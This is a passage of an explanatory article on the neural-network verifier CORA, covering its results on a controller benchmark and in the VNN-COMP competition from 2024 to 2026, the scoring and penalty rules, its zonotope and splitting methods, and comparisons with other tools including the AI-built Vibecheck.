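Verification also depends on how a network was trained, which the navigation benchmark tests. A robot has to avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and finish in a goal region. The benchmark provides two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states. The second was trained with set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). This method represents the uncertainty about a state as a set and adjusts the network's weights using the whole set.

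CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, a factor of about 180. In 2024 it could not verify the standard controller, and since 2025 it has done so only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. The robust controller was also easier for the other tools to verify. CROWN-Reach was about six times as fast on the robust controller as on the standard one and needed 25 pieces instead of 640, while JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

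The tools use different methods, so the advantage is not specific to CORA. It was largest for CORA, though, perhaps because the same group developed both the training method and the tool. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, which is too few to tell how large the gain would usually be. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extends the training method to networks that serve as barrier certificates, the kind of safety proof that PRoTECT uses in the nonlinear category.

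### How far the results are comparable

All the tools run on the same 64-core server, but their computing times depend on each team's tuning and on how much runs in parallel, as well as on the quality of the methods. CORA's team describes its settings as a balance between precision and speed, and a team that wanted only a proof might choose differently. CROWN-Reach can process many pieces of a starting set in parallel, while JuliaReach processed the 240 pieces of one benchmark one after another.

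The programming language and its software can also affect running time. CORA is written in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia, and immrax uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code. Changes to the Julia compiler had slowed JuliaReach, so its team rewrote the affected libraries. In the 2026 results, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, with the same number of pieces and the same precision settings.

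The results for immrax are the hardest to compare, because it assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously instead of holding it for a whole period. This can change whether a property holds. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle must be at most 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this, but immrax found a run that violates it. Both results can be correct, because the property holds only narrowly with the original, periodic controller. The starting angle is now limited to 1.175, but in 2022 it could be as large as 1.2, and CORA, JuliaReach and NNV all found violations.

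It is unclear what immrax found on the attitude control benchmark, in which a network turns a rigid body such as a satellite. The 2026 results table lists the property as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues contains the same contradiction, and its discussion section, like the table, describes the property as falsified. The benchmark requires the system to avoid an unsafe set but then describes the goal as showing that this requirement does not hold, which may have caused the confusion.

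The networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest has 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The results therefore apply to small controllers that act on a few measured quantities, not to networks that steer a vehicle from camera images.

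## CORA in the ranked neural-network competition, VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP tests CORA on neural networks that do not control a system, ranging from small fully connected networks to image classifiers with millions of weights. CORA ranked seventh of eight tools in 2024, fourth of seven in 2025 and sixth of thirteen in 2026.

### Points and penalties

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, which is either a proof that the property holds or a valid counterexample (an input that violates it). A wrong answer costs 150 points. "Unknown", a crash and a timeout all earn nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers, a tool's score on a benchmark is

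$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; 10c - 150w)}{\text{points of the best tool}}$$

and its total is the sum over all benchmarks. Speed has not counted since 2024, as long as the tool answers within the time limit.

The 2026 benchmark sat_relu encodes 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. CORA earned 990 points for 99 correct answers and lost 150 for one wrong answer, leaving it with 840. The best tools earned 1,000, so CORA's score was 84.0. It would have scored 99.0 if it had answered "unknown" on the instance it got wrong. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right.

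How much a mistake lowers a tool's total score also depends on the size of the benchmark. In 2025 CORA made one mistake on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances, and lost 1.4 points from its total. It also made one mistake on cersyve, which has 12 instances about safety certificates for controllers, and lost 91.7 points.

The participating teams vote on which benchmarks count toward the main ranking. Those with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the others form an extended track with its own ranking.

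### How CORA looks for unsafe inputs

CORA encloses the network's possible outputs and checks whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe ones. In 2024 the team described using mainly polynomial zonotopes as enclosures. Since 2025 CORA has used ordinary zonotopes, which a graphics processor (GPU) can pass through a layer in batches, processing each whole batch at once.

Batches are useful because the first enclosure is often too loose, and CORA then has to split the problem into many smaller ones. For example, the whole network could be the ReLU neuron from the previous section, whose input $x$ lies between $-1$ and $2$, and the property could be that the output $y$ always stays above $-0.1$. This holds because ReLU never returns a negative number, but the straight-line enclosure allows outputs down to $-\frac{2}{3}$.

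One remedy is to split the input range. If CORA splits it at the midpoint, 0.5, the enclosure for the left half still reaches down to $-\frac{1}{3}$, so CORA has to split again. The other remedy is to split the neuron into the cases $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$. The enclosure is then exact in both cases, and the proof succeeds. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

Before splitting further, CORA can use the property itself to rule out inputs. Write the input as $x = 0.5 + 1.5\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between $-1$ and $1$. The enclosure of the output contains the same factor $\alpha$, plus a factor $\beta$ for the approximation error:

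$$y = \tfrac{2}{3} + \alpha + \tfrac{1}{3}\beta$$

Even with $\beta = -1$, an output of $-0.1$ or less requires $\alpha \le -0.433$, which means $x \le -0.15$. All inputs above $-0.15$ are therefore safe. CORA then encloses the network again for the remaining inputs, from $-1$ to $-0.15$. ReLU returns 0 for all of them, so CORA proves the property without splitting.

Koller, Ladner, Kellner and Althoff call the common set of factors a "shared latent space" in their 2026 competition paper. The input set and the output enclosure both depend on these factors, so a condition on the outputs also restricts the inputs. This restriction never discards an unsafe input, because the enclosure contains every output the network can produce. CORA repeats the step, and each round can leave a smaller set of possibly unsafe inputs and a tighter enclosure.

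The method becomes harder to apply as the number of inputs grows. Halving each of five input ranges gives 32 pieces, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving each of those ranges would give 2^3,072 pieces, far too many to check. Splitting neurons avoids this problem, but the sets also become large. A zonotope with one generator for each of the 3,072 values takes more than nine million numbers to describe.

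### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 CORA scored 251.7 of a possible 1,200 points. The scoring program counted 101 of its answers as wrong. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that CORA and another tool, NeuralSAT, had reported correct results in a slightly different format from the one required. With the format corrected, CORA rose to 439.5 points but stayed seventh, while NeuralSAT rose from last place with no points to second with 1,113.1.

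CORA did much better in 2025, scoring 987.2 of 1,600 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). By then it had the new refinement step and both kinds of splitting. In 2026 it scored 1,055.5 of 2,400, so its share of possible points fell from 62 to 44 percent.

This fall came entirely from a change in which benchmarks were included. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and CORA scored nothing on the eight that were added, seven of which had been in the extended track in 2025. On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track in both years, CORA's share rose from 62 to 66 percent.

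Even that rise is not clear evidence that the tool improved. CORA gained a net 68.3 points across the 16 benchmarks, but 91.7 on cersyve alone, where it avoided the previous year's mistake. It also improved on malware classification and scored on an image-generation benchmark for the first time, but it lost points on most of the others.

### The 2026 results by benchmark

The table lists the 13 regular benchmarks on which CORA scored in 2026, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. The last two columns give the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples.

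| Benchmark | Instances | CORA's score | CORA | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 72 | 100 | 64 + 8 | 64 + 8 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 100 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 98.9 | 137 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 96.9 | 19 + 12 | 20 + 12 |
| CORA benchmark | 180 | 92.1 | 21 + 119 | 25 + 127 |
| cersyve | 12 | 91.7 | 5 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 90.9 | 90 + 0 | 93 + 6 |
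| sat_relu | 100 | 84.0 | 50 + 49, one wrong | 50 + 50 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 84.0 | 116 + 10 | 121 + 29 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 83.1 | 258 + 639 | 418 + 662 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 72.6 | 45 + 0 | 45 + 17 |
| cGAN | 21 | 35.0 | 0 + 7 | 8 + 12 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 26.4 | 14 + 0 | 14 + 39 |

CORA is strongest on small, fully connected networks. It solved all but two of the 186 instances in ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. CORA also scored 100 on distribution shift and LinearizeNN, but those scores are weaker evidence of its strength because five other tools matched it on the first and eight on the second.

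CORA entered two benchmarks with larger image classifiers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and solved none of the 400 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 337. That tool, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes linear bounds on the neurons and combines them with branch and bound.

CORA found no counterexamples on three benchmarks where other tools did: Collins RUL (predicting how long an aircraft component will last), MetaRoom (recognising indoor objects from slightly different camera positions) and SoundnessBench. A year earlier, CORA had found all 23 counterexamples on Collins RUL and five on MetaRoom, so a fault in the 2026 submission seems more likely than a limit of the method. The report does not explain the change. If CORA had found all the known counterexamples on Collins RUL and MetaRoom and avoided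 its mistake on sat_relu, it would have gained about 50 points but still come sixth.

CORA came eighth on the benchmark that its own team proposed. The benchmark uses networks with seven layers of 250 neurons to classify digits, house numbers and small photographs. The team trained the networks in three ways, including its own set-based method, and set a time limit of about 30 seconds per instance to reward fast verification. CORA solved 140 of the 180 instances. The two best tools solved 152 each, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 147.

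CORA scored 158.0 of 600 points in the extended track and came last of the six tools that scored any points. It competed in only two of the six benchmarks, both variants of ACAS Xu, and scored 64.0 and 94.0 on them.

### Coverage and strength

A tool can reach the same total by doing well on a few benchmarks or moderately on many. The next table distinguishes these two cases for the eight best tools in the 2026 regular track.

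| Tool | Total | Benchmarks with points | Average on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 97.7 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 24 | 94.9 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 75.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 20 | 86.3 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 19 | 60.5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 13 | 81.2 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 91.0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 20 | 49.2 |

CORA's average is well above that of NNV, which finished one place ahead. But this average leaves out four benchmarks that CORA entered without solving anything, and including them lowers it to 62.1. CORA did not enter the other seven regular benchmarks, which include vision transformers, object detection and power-grid models.

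Whether NNV or CORA ranked higher depended on the vote on which benchmarks to include in the regular track. On the 16 benchmarks already in the track in 2025, CORA scored a total of 1,055.5 points in 2026 and NNV scored 1,055.0. NNV earned another 94.5 points on four of the eight added benchmarks, which put it in fifth place, ahead of CORA.

The number of benchmarks CORA covered also helped its ranking. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, finished one place behind CORA with 11 benchmarks. On the eight benchmarks where both tools scored, Bright had 777 points and CORA 730, so someone who wanted to verify one of those networks would have had more reason to choose Bright.

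Low-ranked tools can be the best choice for a particular task. nnenum, in 11th place, solved every instance of Collins RUL, and SobolBox, in 12th, solved every instance of TLL Verify Bench. However, SobolBox searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as verified if it finds no violation, so it is not a sound verifier and its correct answers there are not proofs.

The ranking also doesn't show how easy many of the instances are. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple to measure this. The tool searches for a counterexample, then tries a standard method for bounding the outputs, and stops if neither works. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances (46 percent), while CORA solved 1,776 (53 percent). CORA's total score was still almost 60 percent higher, partly because SuperSimple got 14 answers wrong on sat_relu and so scored nothing there.

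### When two tools contradict each other

If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. Because machines can round numbers differently, some counterexamples in 2025 violated a property on the tool's machine but not on the organisers'. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with a strict check and one that allowed a deviation of one millionth.

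The tolerance raised CORA's number of wrong answers from 2 to 20. The 18 additional ones were all supposed proofs on SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. According to its proposers, every instance that year had a counterexample, so none of CORA's 18 proofs could be right. CORA had still earned 180 points for them under the strict ranking. Under the same ranking, α,β-CROWN had earned points for counterexamples to all 50 instances, so both tools received points for contradictory answers on 18 of them.

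CORA stayed fourth despite these errors. With the tolerance, it had −2,700 points on SoundnessBench, but a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so it lost only the 36.0 points it had received there. Its total fell from 987.2 to 954.6. The 18 false proofs matter much more to anyone relying on CORA's proofs than a loss of 33 points suggests.

The tolerance had a larger effect on NNV, which had reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100. Nineteen of them now counted as wrong, so its score there fell from 100 to 0 and it dropped from fifth place to sixth. The score of α,β-CROWN on the same benchmark rose from 67.9 to 100, although its answers had not changed, because scores are scaled relative to the best tool.

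For 2026 the organisers introduced a two-level rule for counterexamples. The input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output, computed with a fixed software version, also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points but cannot be used to penalise another tool.

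If a property requires the output to stay below 1, a counterexample with output 1.00001 refutes a claimed proof. One with output 0.99995 does not, although it still earns points, and one with output 0.99 counts as wrong. The rule protects a tool with a correct proof from losing points over a rounding error, but contradictory answers can both earn points in borderline cases.

CORA had one wrong answer under this rule. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench also includes properties that hold, and CORA reported 14 proofs on it without a penalty, as did Vibecheck and PyRAT. This was a clear improvement on the previous year, although CORA found none of the 45 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found on this benchmark.

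The rule cannot expose a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark in 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's result is somewhat suspect because it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, but the result still lowered every other tool's score. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply checkable proofs.

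Penalties also decided third place in 2026. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP but scored nothing there because it got 86 wrong. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have earned 89.2 points and passed PyRAT by about one point.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, a new tool, placed second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes under human direction. It combines several known techniques, including zonotopes and bounds similar to those of α,β-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that may be new.

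Vibecheck scored 97 percent as many points as α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck also scored far more than the 489.3 points of nnenum, which the same two researchers entered with a colleague. Bak had developed verifiers for years and could judge what the AI produced, so the result does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

Vibecheck matched or beat CORA on every benchmark in both tracks. A tool's place in VNN-COMP is therefore weak evidence of how much original research went into it, since two people with an AI agent could combine published methods into a better-performing tool within months. Many of the benchmarks had appeared in earlier years, so the pair had plenty to test against. But Vibecheck also did well on a new benchmark of image classifiers that are especially hard to verify, solving 33 of 60 instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN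 and none for CORA.
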